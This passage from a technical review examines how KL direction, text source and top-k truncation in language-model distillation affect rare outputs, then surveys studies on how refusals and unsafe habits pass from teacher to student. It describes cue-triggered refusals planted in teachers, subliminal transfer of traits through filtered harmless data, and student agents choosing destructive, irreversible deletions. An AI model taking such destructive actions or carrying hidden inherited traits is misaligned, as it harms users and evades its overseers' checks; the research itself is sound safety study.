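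Many papers treat the direction of the KL and the source of the text as a single choice, because the two are linked when the KL is taken over whole replies. That KL equals the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over the teacher's text for forward KL and the student's text for reverse KL. The on-policy approach to language models, which trains the student on its own text, goes back mainly to two methods published in 2024. MiniLLM minimises reverse KL over whole replies, and generalised knowledge distillation (GKD) lets engineers pair the student's text with other divergences. Engineers who define the loss token by token can use either direction with either model's text.

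### When the direction matters

Nicolas Zucchet and Scott Linderman examine these choices separately in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. They show that when the student is already close to the teacher, the two directions of KL have almost the same value and gradient, whoever wrote the text. But if the student starts far from the teacher, the direction can matter even when the student is capable of copying the teacher exactly.

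"Close" here means that the ratio of the two probabilities is near 1 for every token. Suppose the teacher opens its reply to some request with a clarifying question 1% of the time, and the student does so one time in a million. The reverse KL is only 0.01, even though the student's probability is 10,000 times too low. Zucchet and Linderman point out that a small average KL can occur despite errors like this one, and that the two gradients differ most on such unlikely tokens.

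The formulas for the gradients show how large the difference is. Let p be the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score for that token is

forward KL: q − p

reverse KL: q · ( log(q/p) − KL ),

where KL is the reverse KL over all the tokens at that position. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive both and draw attention to the factor q in front of the reverse-KL gradient. As the student's probability approaches zero, so does the gradient, even if the teacher uses the token often.

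Training moves each score against its gradient. The next table gives the resulting push on a token's score when that token has only one alternative. A positive push makes the token more likely.

| Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Forward-KL push | Reverse-KL push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | +0.0010 | +0.00095 |
| 1% | 0.1% | +0.0090 | +0.0023 |
| 1% | 0.01% | +0.0099 | +0.00046 |
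| 1% | 0.0001% | +0.0100 | +0.0000092 |
| 0.0001% | 1% | −0.0100 | −0.091 |

When the student's probability for the token is 0.9%, the two pushes are nearly equal, as the result about close matches predicts. When it is one in a million, the forward push is about 1,000 times the reverse push. If training adjusted only this token's score, with a learning rate of 1, the student's probability would double after about 69 steps under forward KL and about 56,000 under reverse KL. Real optimisers rescale their updates, so these numbers aren't forecasts. But the student's parameters also affect thousands of other tokens, and the pushes from those tokens can easily outweigh a reverse push of 0.0000092. Reverse KL can therefore fail to teach a behaviour that the student almost never produces.

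The last row shows the opposite case, in which the student produces a token that the teacher hardly ever does. Reverse KL pushes that token down about nine times as hard as forward KL. The reverse push also keeps growing as the teacher's probability falls, whereas the forward push never exceeds 1 in size. Piskorz and colleagues warn that very large reverse-KL gradients can make training unstable.

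### Entropy and the spread of the student's outputs

Most studies of distillation don't track individual rare outputs. They measure entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probability. For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman prove an exact relationship. When training has reached an optimum,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL,

where all three are averages over the training text.

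The proof uses the fact that a language model can sharpen or flatten its predictions by multiplying all its scores by the same number. At an optimum, a tiny change of this kind can't lower the loss, so the average score of the teacher's tokens must equal that of the student's tokens. The student's entropy then equals its *cross-entropy*, the average of −log q over the teacher's tokens. Cross-entropy is always the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, so if a teacher has an entropy of 0.30 nats and the student can't get the forward KL below 0.05, the student's entropy will be 0.35.

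Ordinary pretraining is a form of forward-KL distillation in which the "teacher" is whatever process produced the text, so a fully trained model's entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that the two matched closely in OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of open models with 70 million to 32 billion parameters. They infer that pretrained models tend to assign some probability to text that wouldn't occur in the data, rather than being overconfident about the most likely text.

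Reverse KL has no such identity. It can be split into two parts:

reverse KL = − Σ q log p − student's entropy.

Minimising the first part moves the student towards the teacher's favourite tokens, while the second part rewards the student for spreading its probability over more tokens. The first part usually has the stronger effect, so the student's entropy falls below the teacher's. But if the teacher's probabilities are nearly even, the first part hardly depends on what the student does, and the second part has the stronger effect. In a small simulated language model with 64 tokens, reverse KL lowered entropy until the student had too many contexts to learn or the teacher's probabilities became too even, and then raised it.

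The same simulation tested the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a setting that interpolates between forward and reverse KL. Early in training, entropy fell smoothly as the setting moved towards reverse KL. By the end of training, this decline had become an abrupt drop at one point in the range. An engineer who tuned the setting in short trial runs could therefore get much less variety than expected in a long run.

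Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 teachers of three sizes into a student with 0.6 billion parameters to compare the effects of KL direction and text source. They used maths problems and computed KL over the full vocabulary at every token. For each teacher, they tested both directions of KL on both teacher-written and student-written text, for twelve runs in total. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every pairing. Student-written text raised entropy a little, but the direction of KL had two to three times as much effect. The low entropy that researchers often report after on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from reverse KL. However, Zucchet and Linderman ran each combination only once, and they discarded about a third of the teachers' solutions for not reaching a final answer within the length limit. This filter may account for some of the difference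 between the two kinds of text.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, so it doesn't show which rare outputs a student has kept. A teacher that opens with an answer 99% of the time and a clarifying question 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.056 nats at that token. A student that gives the 1% to a meaningless word instead has the same entropy. A student trained with forward KL can have more entropy than its teacher because it gives a little probability to hundreds of tokens the teacher never uses. If a student drops the clarifying question, its entropy falls by 0.056 nats at one position, which would be too small to notice in an average over a long reply.

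### What changes when the student writes the text

Piskorz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of text written by the student with text written by the teacher. They distilled Llama teachers with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They varied the text source, the direction of KL and the learning rate independently, and ran each combination three times. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Average accuracy was 71% to 73% in every combination that used forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

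They then generated text from blends of the two models, ranging from blends that strongly favoured the teacher's choices to ones that strongly favoured the student's. On an arithmetic task, forward KL kept accuracy above 80% across the whole range. Reverse KL did well at the lower learning rate when the text favoured the student's choices, but got worse as the text shifted towards the teacher's. This fits the gradients, since reverse KL mostly corrects tokens that the student already uses and so works best on text where those tokens come up.

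Two of their measurements bear more directly on uncommon outputs. One is the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a problem is correct. A method that a student uses 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of appearing in ten attempts, so this measure partly reflects answers other than the student's most likely one. With text that favoured the student's choices, forward and reverse KL did about equally well on a single attempt, but forward KL did significantly better over ten. The measure still can't show whether the extra solutions were ones the teacher would use.

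In another experiment, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish and checked how often the student later did so. The student switched to Spanish almost completely in three of the four combinations of training text (the teacher's or its own) and KL direction (forward or reverse). It mostly stayed in English when trained on its own text with reverse KL. The researchers suggest that once the student has begun a reply in English, the teacher also assigns high probability to English continuations, so the student can keep reverse KL low without ever producing Spanish. The experiment doesn't test rare behaviours, because the teacher normally reasoned in Spanish, but it shows that on-policy reverse KL can block even a common behaviour if the student doesn't start with it. The same mechanism could block an unwanted quirk of style or a useful precaution.

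Whether the teacher or the student writes the training text also determines how much of a behaviour the student can practise. If the teacher refuses a certain kind of request 1% of the time, 1,000 of its replies to such requests will contain about ten refusals, along with whatever explanation or safer alternative follows. A student that begins a refusal one time in a million would have to write about a million replies to produce one. The gradients suggest that the four combinations would behave as follows.

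- **Teacher's text, forward KL:** the student learns both to begin a refusal and to complete it.
- **Teacher's text, reverse KL:** the student may learn how to complete a refusal but still hardly ever begin one.
- **Student's text, forward KL:** the student first learns to begin refusals, and the teacher can correct the rest once they appear.
- **Student's text, reverse KL:** the student gets almost no push to begin, and so almost no practice at continuing.

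Another weakness in this situation is that most on-policy training treats the student's text as fixed and scores each token separately. Zucchet and Linderman describe this as crediting a token only for its immediate loss. The tokens that begin a refusal therefore get no credit for any close match with the teacher that might follow.

Text that favoured the student's own choices did help in the Llama experiments. Students trained on it scored 10% to 15% higher on a harder version of the arithmetic task, under both directions of KL, although this lead didn't reliably last through further reinforcement learning. Piskorz and colleagues found no sign in distillation that such text also protects older abilities, a benefit Chen and colleagues had credited it with. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks depended much more on the learning rate than on the choice of text, changing by at most 1.3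 percentage points at the lower rate and falling by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. The distilled students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

### Statistical limits of reverse-KL distillation

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, ask how many replies a learner needs to pick a student whose reverse KL is close to the best in a fixed set, even if none of the students in the set matches the teacher exactly. They compare learning from text written by the student with learning from text written by the teacher. They also compare a teacher that reveals its whole distribution at each token with one that reveals only the probability of the token in the text.

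The difficult combination is text by the student and one probability per token. In the worst case, the number of replies needed is then larger by a factor that grows roughly as

m / log(em),

where m is the smallest of three numbers: the possible actions, the candidate students, and the most times likelier any reply can be under a candidate than under the teacher. If m is 1,000, this expression is about 126. The teacher might strongly prefer a token that the student hasn't tried, and asking about other tokens doesn't reveal which one it is. Text by the teacher shows its preferences directly, so one probability per token is enough. This matters in practice because some on-policy methods query the teacher only about the token the student wrote.

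Liu and colleagues also prove that training with common on-policy objectives can produce the wrong student even with complete information about the teacher. In their example, a bad student often gets into a situation that a good student would handle badly but seldom reach. If training starts with the bad student, most of the text it generates comes from that situation. The good student scores worse on this text, so training keeps the bad one.

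The paper's remedy gives less weight to situations that the candidate student would rarely reach, and caps the loss on any one reply at 1. With these changes, learning from the student's text reaches the best possible guarantee if the teacher's whole distribution is available. The method requires a score for every candidate student, so engineers can't apply it directly to a neural network, and the paper includes no experiments.

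The cap could also hide rare but serious failures. If one reply in 1,000 were so unlike the teacher's that its loss was 20, the method would count that loss as 1. This makes the estimates more stable, but someone who cared mainly about that reply would want to count its full loss.

### Comparing only the likeliest tokens

A language model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, and comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for all of them at every position takes a lot of memory. Many engineers therefore use *top-k truncation*, which compares only the k most likely tokens according to the teacher, or sometimes the student. The total probability of the other tokens is called the *tail*. Engineers can discard it and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, or keep it in a *tail bucket*, which treats the other tokens as a single extra token.

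Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, found that leaving the tail, the tokens the teacher considers unlikely, out of the loss can make the student give it more probability. They trained the student on its own text using reverse KL over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. This loss doesn't directly change the scores of tokens outside that set, and its changes to the 16 scores sum to zero. If the student gives one of the 16 too much probability, training lowers that token's score and raises the others in the set. Lowering a likely token's score removes more probability than raising an unlikely token's score by the same amount adds, so some probability moves to the tail.

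The tail grew in all three pairs of models the researchers tested. In one pair, with 7 billion parameters each, the student's tail rose from near zero to about 60%. The teacher's tail reached about 50% on the same text, because the student was generating passages on which the teacher's predictions were also uncertain. The student's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 69%, compared with 78% when the researchers used a tail bucket, which kept the tail close to zero. The problem was worst when the teacher was much more capable than the student and k was 64 or less.

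So truncation can make unlikely outputs much more common without preserving the teacher's own rare behaviours. A tail bucket fixes the total but not its contents. If the teacher's 1% tail consists entirely of safety warnings and the student's consists of nonsense, the bucket's loss is zero. Huang and Wei show that the loss falls short of the full reverse KL by

student's tail × KL between the two tails,

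where each tail is rescaled to add up to 1. They treat this as negligible because the tails become tiny. It probably is negligible for accuracy in maths, but a tail can be tiny and still contain the only warnings the teacher gives.

The next table shows what happens to a token outside the compared set. The last row covers rescaling only the teacher's probabilities, as some forward-KL methods do.

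| Treatment of the tail | Push on a token outside the set |
|---|---|
| Discarded for both models | None |
| Tail bucket | Up or down with the whole tail, in proportion to the student's current probability for the token |
| Discarded for the teacher only, with forward KL | Down, in proportion to the student's current probability for the token |

The middle row means that a tail bucket removes forward KL's main advantage. Suppose the clarifying question falls outside the set and is the teacher's entire 1% tail. The student's tail is 0.1%, and the student gives the question a probability of one in a million. With the full vocabulary, the forward push on the question would be 0.01. With a tail bucket it is 0.000009, as weak as the push from reverse KL. Most of the growth in the tail would go to tokens that the student already uses.

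How often a rare token is left out of the set depends on whether the set contains the teacher's top tokens or the student's. The teacher's 17th-likeliest token can't have a probability above 1/17, or 5.9%, so any token more likely than that is always in the teacher's top 16. A token with a probability of 1% is usually in the top 16 too when the teacher strongly favours one token, and may be left out mainly when the teacher spreads probability over many tokens. If the set is the student's, a token to which the student gives a one-in-a-million probability will probably be left out, however often the teacher uses it. The choice of set also affects how spread out the student's distribution is. In Zucchet and Linderman's simulation with the student's set, a smaller k raised entropy when the loss used a tail bucket but had little effect when the loss discarded the tail. With the teacher's set,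 this pattern was reversed early in training.

Huang and Wei tried adding a correction whenever the student writes a token from the tail, which makes the loss equal to the full reverse KL on average. The correction raised average maths accuracy from 53.6% to 54.4% with one pair of models and left it almost unchanged with another. It would also do little for a behaviour that the student produces one time in a million, since it would apply only that often.

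According to Huang and Wei, Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2026 that forward KL gives unlikely tokens too little probability when the student trains on text generated by the teacher, even when it compares the full vocabulary. This is compatible with the rise in entropy under forward KL, because a student can spread probability more evenly over the likely tokens and still give too little to the unlikely ones.

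### Switching between the two directions

Several methods published in 2026 try to keep the benefits of on-policy reverse KL while losing less variety. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how much variety was lost in solutions to competition maths problems. The teacher's entropy was at least 1 nat at 18.5% of its tokens, compared with only 6.8% for a student trained with reverse KL.

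The method always uses reverse KL and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. The rationale is that several continuations are sensible when entropy is high, but the student should copy the most likely one when it is low. On six maths benchmarks, the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts was 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation, and the largest student gained the most.

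The threshold is too high to protect an isolated rare choice. If the teacher's probability is split 99% to 1% between two tokens, the entropy is 0.056, and even an equal split gives only 0.69. The teacher would need about 15 alternatives at 1% each to trigger the forward KL, which then covers only the teacher's top 16 tokens and lowers the probability of all the others. The method preserves variety where the teacher has many options, but a behaviour such as an occasional warning in an otherwise predictable reply would still depend on reverse KL.

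*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) uses forward KL at every token of the student's text because it still affects tokens that the student rarely produces. The student's target extrapolates beyond the teacher. If the teacher's own later training had made a token more likely, the target makes it more likely still. In the main test, with a 4-billion-parameter student, the full method averaged 47.2% on three maths benchmarks. Replacing forward KL with reverse KL lowered this to 44.4%, or to 45.4% if the loss also pushed probability into the teacher's top 16 tokens. Removing the extrapolation lowered it to 34.2%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the direction of KL.

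In a test with a smaller student, forward KL without extrapolation scored 18.9%, compared with 14.2% for ordinary on-policy distillation. These results support forward KL for learning things the student doesn't yet do, but each comes from one training run, and none measures whether a rare behaviour survived. The target is zero for every token outside the teacher's top 16, so forward KL pushes those tokens towards zero. Within the top 16, extrapolation could greatly change a rare token's probability. At the usual setting, the limit on the target's distance from the teacher would allow a token's probability to rise from 1% to about 36%. Whether that is good depends on whether the teacher's earlier training favoured the right tokens.

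Fang and colleagues also tested the entropy-switching method. It beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 4.4 and 3.5 points with two pairs of models but did 0.8 points worse with a third, so its benefit seems to depend on the models.

*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) proposes *entropy-aware mixing*, which uses the student's entropy instead of the teacher's. The student learns from a blend of its own distribution and the teacher's, and the teacher's share is small where the student puts nearly all its probability on one token and larger where the student's probability is more spread out. The method is meant to avoid *confident conflicts*, in which the training text contains a token that the student gives very low probability while giving another token high probability. In solutions to maths problems, these conflicts often involved spaces, formatting symbols and fragments of arithmetic, and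 training the student to copy such details can damage its other abilities. A student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when it learned from blended text and 51.6% when it learned from the teacher's text. Blended text also led to slightly better scores on most of the maths tests.

For rare behaviours, the blend can cancel the advantage of forward KL. It multiplies the forward push by the teacher's share, which in the on-policy version is the student's entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and then squared. If the student gives the clarifying question a one-in-a-million chance and is otherwise certain to answer, the push becomes more than a billion times weaker. The push also weakens when the student is nearly certain to answer a dangerous request that the teacher would refuse, and the method treats this the same way as a disagreement about spacing.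 The off-policy version gives the teacher more influence in such cases because it uses the fourth root of the scaled entropy instead of the square.

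## Which refusals and unsafe habits pass from teacher model to student model

Most of the distillation experiments above measured accuracy or entropy, but other researchers have counted refusals and unsafe actions directly. They usually give a teacher an unusual habit, train students on its output and check whether the students pick up the habit. Whether they do depends partly on how many of the teacher's probabilities the students are trained on, and partly on whether the habit affects nearly everything the teacher writes or only its replies to a few requests.

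### Refusals that depend on a cue

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, ran the closest test of a rare conditional refusal. They trained teacher models to refuse any request containing a certain cue and to answer normally otherwise. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests with the cue and 2% to 6% of the same requests without it. Like refusing a dangerous request, refusing when the cue appears is a fixed response to a rare situation, although here the requests were harmless and the refusals were a fault.

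The teachers then answered 3,000 ordinary questions, and none of the answers demonstrated the cued refusal. Some students learned from the text alone (sequence distillation). Others also learned from the teacher's scores for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position (logit distillation). The next table shows how often students refused requests containing the cue that transferred best.

| Student | Before distillation | Sequence distillation | Logit distillation |
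|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same size as its teacher | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, same size as its teacher | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, smaller | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Mansurov and colleagues tested four cues and repeated the experiment with lists of numbers in place of ordinary answers. Across all the cues and both kinds of data, students refused cued requests 20.47% of the time after logit distillation and 1.72% after sequence distillation, compared with 2.19% before distillation. After logit distillation, the refusal rate averaged about 31% with ordinary answers and 10% with numbers.

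Most of these figures come from a single training run, and they don't compare forward and reverse KL divergence. The two methods differ in how much of the teacher's distribution the student is trained on, and Mansurov and colleagues don't state which direction of KL their logit loss used.

The result does show that matching the teacher on ordinary questions can change how a student responds to a situation missing from its data. Training the teacher to refuse on a cue probably also slightly changed its probabilities on ordinary questions. Suppose it raised the chance of opening with a refusal from 0.01% to 0.1%. A sample of 3,000 replies would then contain about three refusals, and a student could easily fail to learn from so few. With logit distillation, the student would be trained on the increased probability at every question.

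The students that inherited the refusal habit expressed it in their own words. The teachers always refused with the same sentence, which no student reproduced, so a search for that sentence gave an inherited refusal rate of zero. The rates in the table come from a language model that judged whether each reply was a refusal. Some students invented a reason for refusing, such as a supposed typing error in the request. An auditor who looked only for the teachers' wording would miss the inherited habit, and one who read the replies might mistake it for sensible caution.

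### Refusals the student already had

Distillation can also remove refusals that a student had before training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Some of a student's refusals would change even without training, because its answers are partly random. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) separates this random variation from real losses using BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". For example, a question might mention a 29-year-old and a 78-year-old and ask which of them is forgetful.

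Rath counts a refusal as kept if the student answered "unknown" before distillation and still does afterwards. The study therefore compares the student's answers with its own earlier answers, not with the teacher's. It doesn't test dangerous requests.

To measure random variation, Rath resampled answers from the untrained student and counted how many "unknown" answers became stereotyped. To control for the effect of training in general, Rath fine-tuned the same student on the same 51,760 prompts, with human-written answers instead of the teacher's. The last two columns of the next table give the percentage of original "unknown" answers that became stereotyped after training, minus the percentage that did so through resampling alone.

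| Student | "Unknown" answers before training | Changed by resampling alone | Extra loss, human-written answers | Extra loss, teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 0.3% | 3.0 to 6.4 points | 5.8 to 8.0 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 83% | 0.4% | 1.4 points | 3.5 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 14.5% | −6.6 to −2.9 points | −2.5 to 1.4 points |
| OLMo-2-1B | 19% | 27% | 10.0 to 11.0 points | 9.7 to 15.7 points |

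The ranges cover three training runs, except for Phi-3.5-mini, which had only one run of each kind. Gemma and Phi gave stable refusals before training, and both lost about two or three percentage points more of them with distillation than with fine-tuning. SmolLM2 kept about as many refusals after distillation as it did when Rath sampled it again without training. OLMo's refusals were too unstable to show a consistent difference. Without the resampling baseline, OLMo would appear to lose 27% of its refusals even if training had no effect.

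A student's overall refusal rate can hide these losses when the student gains refusals on other questions. In one run, the fine-tuned Gemma answered "unknown" to 82% of the questions, up from 77%, but gave stereotyped answers in 3.4% of the cases where it had previously said "unknown".

In an analysis of ten student-teacher pairs, Rath also found that when a student gave a new stereotyped answer, the teacher had answered "unknown" to the same question in 50% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The students could not learn this by copying, because the teachers' replies in the training data contained almost no refusals.

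Training the student on the teacher's probabilities (logit distillation) didn't reliably help. With Gemma, logit distillation turned 0.7% of the original "unknown" answers into stereotyped ones, compared with 6.2% for sequence distillation. With OLMo, the figures were 47% for logit distillation and 37% for sequence distillation.

Adding refusals to the training data taught the student to choose a refusal option when one was available, even if the question had an answer. Rath made "unknown" answers 1% to 7% of SmolLM2's fine-tuning data, then tested the student on answerable science questions. When the choices included "Cannot be determined", the student picked it for 63% to 95% of the questions, compared with 14% before training. Without that choice, it answered most questions about as accurately as before. Much smaller amounts of refusal data, which paired each unanswerable question with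 an answerable version, preserved more of the original refusals but lowered accuracy on answerable questions.

### Unsafe habits learned from harmless text

A student can pick up a teacher's habit from training text that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues named this effect *subliminal learning* in 2025. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a preference for a particular thing, and had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on the numbers acquired the trait, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

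Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a teacher agent can pass unsafe actions to students through examples that don't contain them. They trained the teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, then had it write 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or producing reports. They discarded any plan that contained a word associated with deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained students on the rest.

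The students were tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could either delete something or take a reversible action like archiving it. When teacher and student were both built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the students' first real action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rates for the three training runs were 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

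Part of this increase came from the teacher's very short plans rather than its deletion habit, because students trained on those plans learned to act immediately instead of investigating first. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks but replaced every deletion with a reversible action. Its students still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

In a more realistic test, the agent could investigate freely and its actions took effect. Students of the deletion-prone teacher destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for students of the reversible-action teacher and 6.4% for the original model. But when a task explicitly forbade destruction, the students acted destructively in at most 3% of trials in nearly every configuration.

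The researchers also checked whether better filtering would stop the transfer. They had a language model review the plans that had passed the keyword filter, and it found only one to remove. Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 41.8% of trials, so the extra check didn't help. In one training run, the rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after that plan was removed, which reflects how unstable the runs are more than the effect of the plan.

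Dang and colleagues suggest that the keyword filter itself may have carried some of the signal. It discarded 39% to 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers' plans, so which tasks remained depended on the teacher's habit. A reviewer who checked each plan separately couldn't detect this. But heavy filtering isn't necessary for transfer, because the habit also passed between larger models whose plans the filter mostly kept. The researchers couldn't identify what carried the habit.

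Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that a more general attitude to harm can pass between different model families. They trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one to accept a risk of harming people when this helped achieve a goal and the other to avoid that risk. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only those that both could answer correctly. The resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

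The researchers then tested students on ManagerBench, where an agent must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. A smaller Qwen student avoided harm in 59% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For a Granite student, from a different company, the figures were 52% and 28%. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and the Granite student showed little difference in that case.

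The two teachers had no consistent effect on how often students refused harmful requests, but the teachers themselves hardly differed in this respect. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% of requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%. The students had almost no difference to inherit, so the experiment doesn't show that refusals are harder to pass on than the trained attitude. Tang and Yen nonetheless take the result as evidence that distillation passes on that attitude more reliably than it changes safety behaviour in general.

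König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, did change how often teachers refused. They suppressed refusals in two teachers by varying amounts, had the teachers answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained students on the answers. They summarised the results with a *transfer ratio*:

transfer ratio = increase in the student's rate of harmful answers / increase in the teacher's rate.

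The transfer ratio is the student's increase divided by the teacher's, where the student's increase is measured against a student of the unaltered teacher. For example, the strongest change to a Qwen teacher raised its rate of harmful answers from 4% to 92%, an increase of 88 points. The altered teacher's student gave harmful answers to 60% of harmful requests, compared with 6% for the unaltered teacher's student, a difference of 54 points. The transfer ratio was therefore 54/88, or 0.61.

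| Teacher | Teacher's rate of harmful answers | Student's rate | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Llama students kept nearly all their refusals until their teacher had lost almost all of its own, whereas the Qwen students' safety declined more steadily. Each rate comes from only 100 requests, so the 60% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. Both models are fairly old, and each student came from the same base model as its teacher. Even so, the results show that harmless answers from a compromised teacher can weaken a student's refusal of harmful requests.

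### Why broad traits pass on more easily than narrow ones

Sequence distillation passed on the deletion habit and the attitude to harm but not the cued refusal. Mansurov and colleagues suggest this is because a broad trait changes the teacher's probabilities at many points in its ordinary text, while a narrow conditional habit changes them only where its condition is present.

To compare the two kinds of text directly, they trained other teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test. Students that learned only from these teachers' text improved on GPQA by 4.8 percentage points with ordinary answers and 3.2 points with lists of numbers. The result for ordinary answers is more convincing because, with the smallest Qwen student, a teacher that hadn't studied GPQA gave no improvement through ordinary answers but a 2-point improvement through numbers. The test has only 198 questions,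 so 3.2 points is about six more correct answers.

Mansurov and colleagues cite two other studies that give more detailed accounts of subliminal learning. Schrodi and colleagues attribute it to a small number of *divergence tokens*, the points in a text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Blank and colleagues attribute it to one direction in the model's internal activations, which the student picks up from the teacher's text. Either account would explain why a broad trait passes on more easily than a cued habit, which would seldom affect text that doesn't contain the cue.

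In Tang and Yen's test of divergence tokens, the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers disagreed at about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those positions out of the training loss reduced the difference in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students from 28 to 20 percentage points for Qwen students and from 23 to 10 for Granite students. Leaving out an equal number of random positions didn't reduce it consistently. Divergence tokens therefore account for a substantial part of the trait's transfer, but not all of it.

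A broad trait appears often even if it affects only 2% of token positions. A 400-token answer would contain about eight divergence tokens, and 3,000 such answers would contain about 24,000. If a narrow habit changed the teacher's output only after a cue, and the cue never appeared, the same answers would contain no examples of it.

Dang and colleagues found some further support for this explanation. They trained a teacher to act destructively only after a certain phrase, and its students inherited none of the habit. However, this may be because the teacher's own habit was weak. Depending on the training run, the teacher took a destructive action first in 18% to 64% of trials with the phrase.

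A behaviour can also be rare without being narrow in this sense. A model refuses harmful requests only when it receives them, yet in König and colleagues' experiment, students picked up the teachers' loss of refusals from answers to harmless prompts. König and colleagues cite earlier work showing that refusals in chat models depend largely on one direction in the model's activations. Suppressing that direction probably also affected the teachers' ordinary answers. How easily a behaviour passes to a student may therefore depend less on how often it appears than on how much the change that produced it altered the rest of the teacher's output.

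### Refusals under different divergences

Several experiments published in 2026 test how the choice of divergence affects refusals. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, distilled a Qwen teacher into a smaller Qwen student, using the student's own replies to 6,000 requests, half of them harmful. When they scored each token separately, forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence all moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's. The student refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

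Reverse KL over whole replies, by contrast, led the student to refuse nearly all of the harmless requests, although the teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Scoring whole replies gives each token credit for how closely the student and teacher agree on the tokens after it. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models agree closely once a refusal has begun, whereas a helpful answer leaves much more room for disagreement.

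Strauss and colleagues show that this is equivalent to copying an altered teacher, whose probability for each token is proportional to

teacher's probability × e^(−divergence over the rest of the reply).

Suppose the teacher begins its reply to a harmless request with a refusal 17.5% of the time, and the divergence over the rest of the reply is 0.5 nats after a refusal and 5 nats after the start of an answer. The weights are 0.175 × e^−0.5 ≈ 0.106 for refusing and 0.825 × e^−5 ≈ 0.0056 for answering. Normalised, these weights train the student towards refusing 95% of the time. This distortion should shrink as the student learns to match the teacher's answers, but the student gets little practice at answering once it refuses nearly everything.

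Other experiments compared the divergences for *self-distillation*, in which the teacher and student are versions of the same model and the teacher has extra information. They disagree about which direction is safer:

- *EOPSA* (2026) found that forward KL gave the best average safety, ahead of both reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence.
- *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared forward KL with an equal mixture of both directions. Forward KL reduced harmful replies from 15.4% to 11.8% but increased refusals of harmless requests from 6.4% to 10.3%. Reverse KL came between the two on both measures.
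- *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) used a model's safe behaviour in widely spoken languages to improve its safety in others. Reverse KL was the safest choice for both models tested. For the Qwen model, attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time on one test, compared with 12.8% under forward KL.

The differences are small, and a safer student isn't necessarily a more faithful copy. If a teacher sometimes complies with harmful requests, a student that never does will score better on safety but match the teacher less closely.

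None of these experiments started with a student that almost never refused. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a behaviour this rare, but it was a formatting error, not a refusal. They trained teachers from four model families to end a list one item early in about 20% of outputs. The students initially made this error in at most one of 808 outputs.

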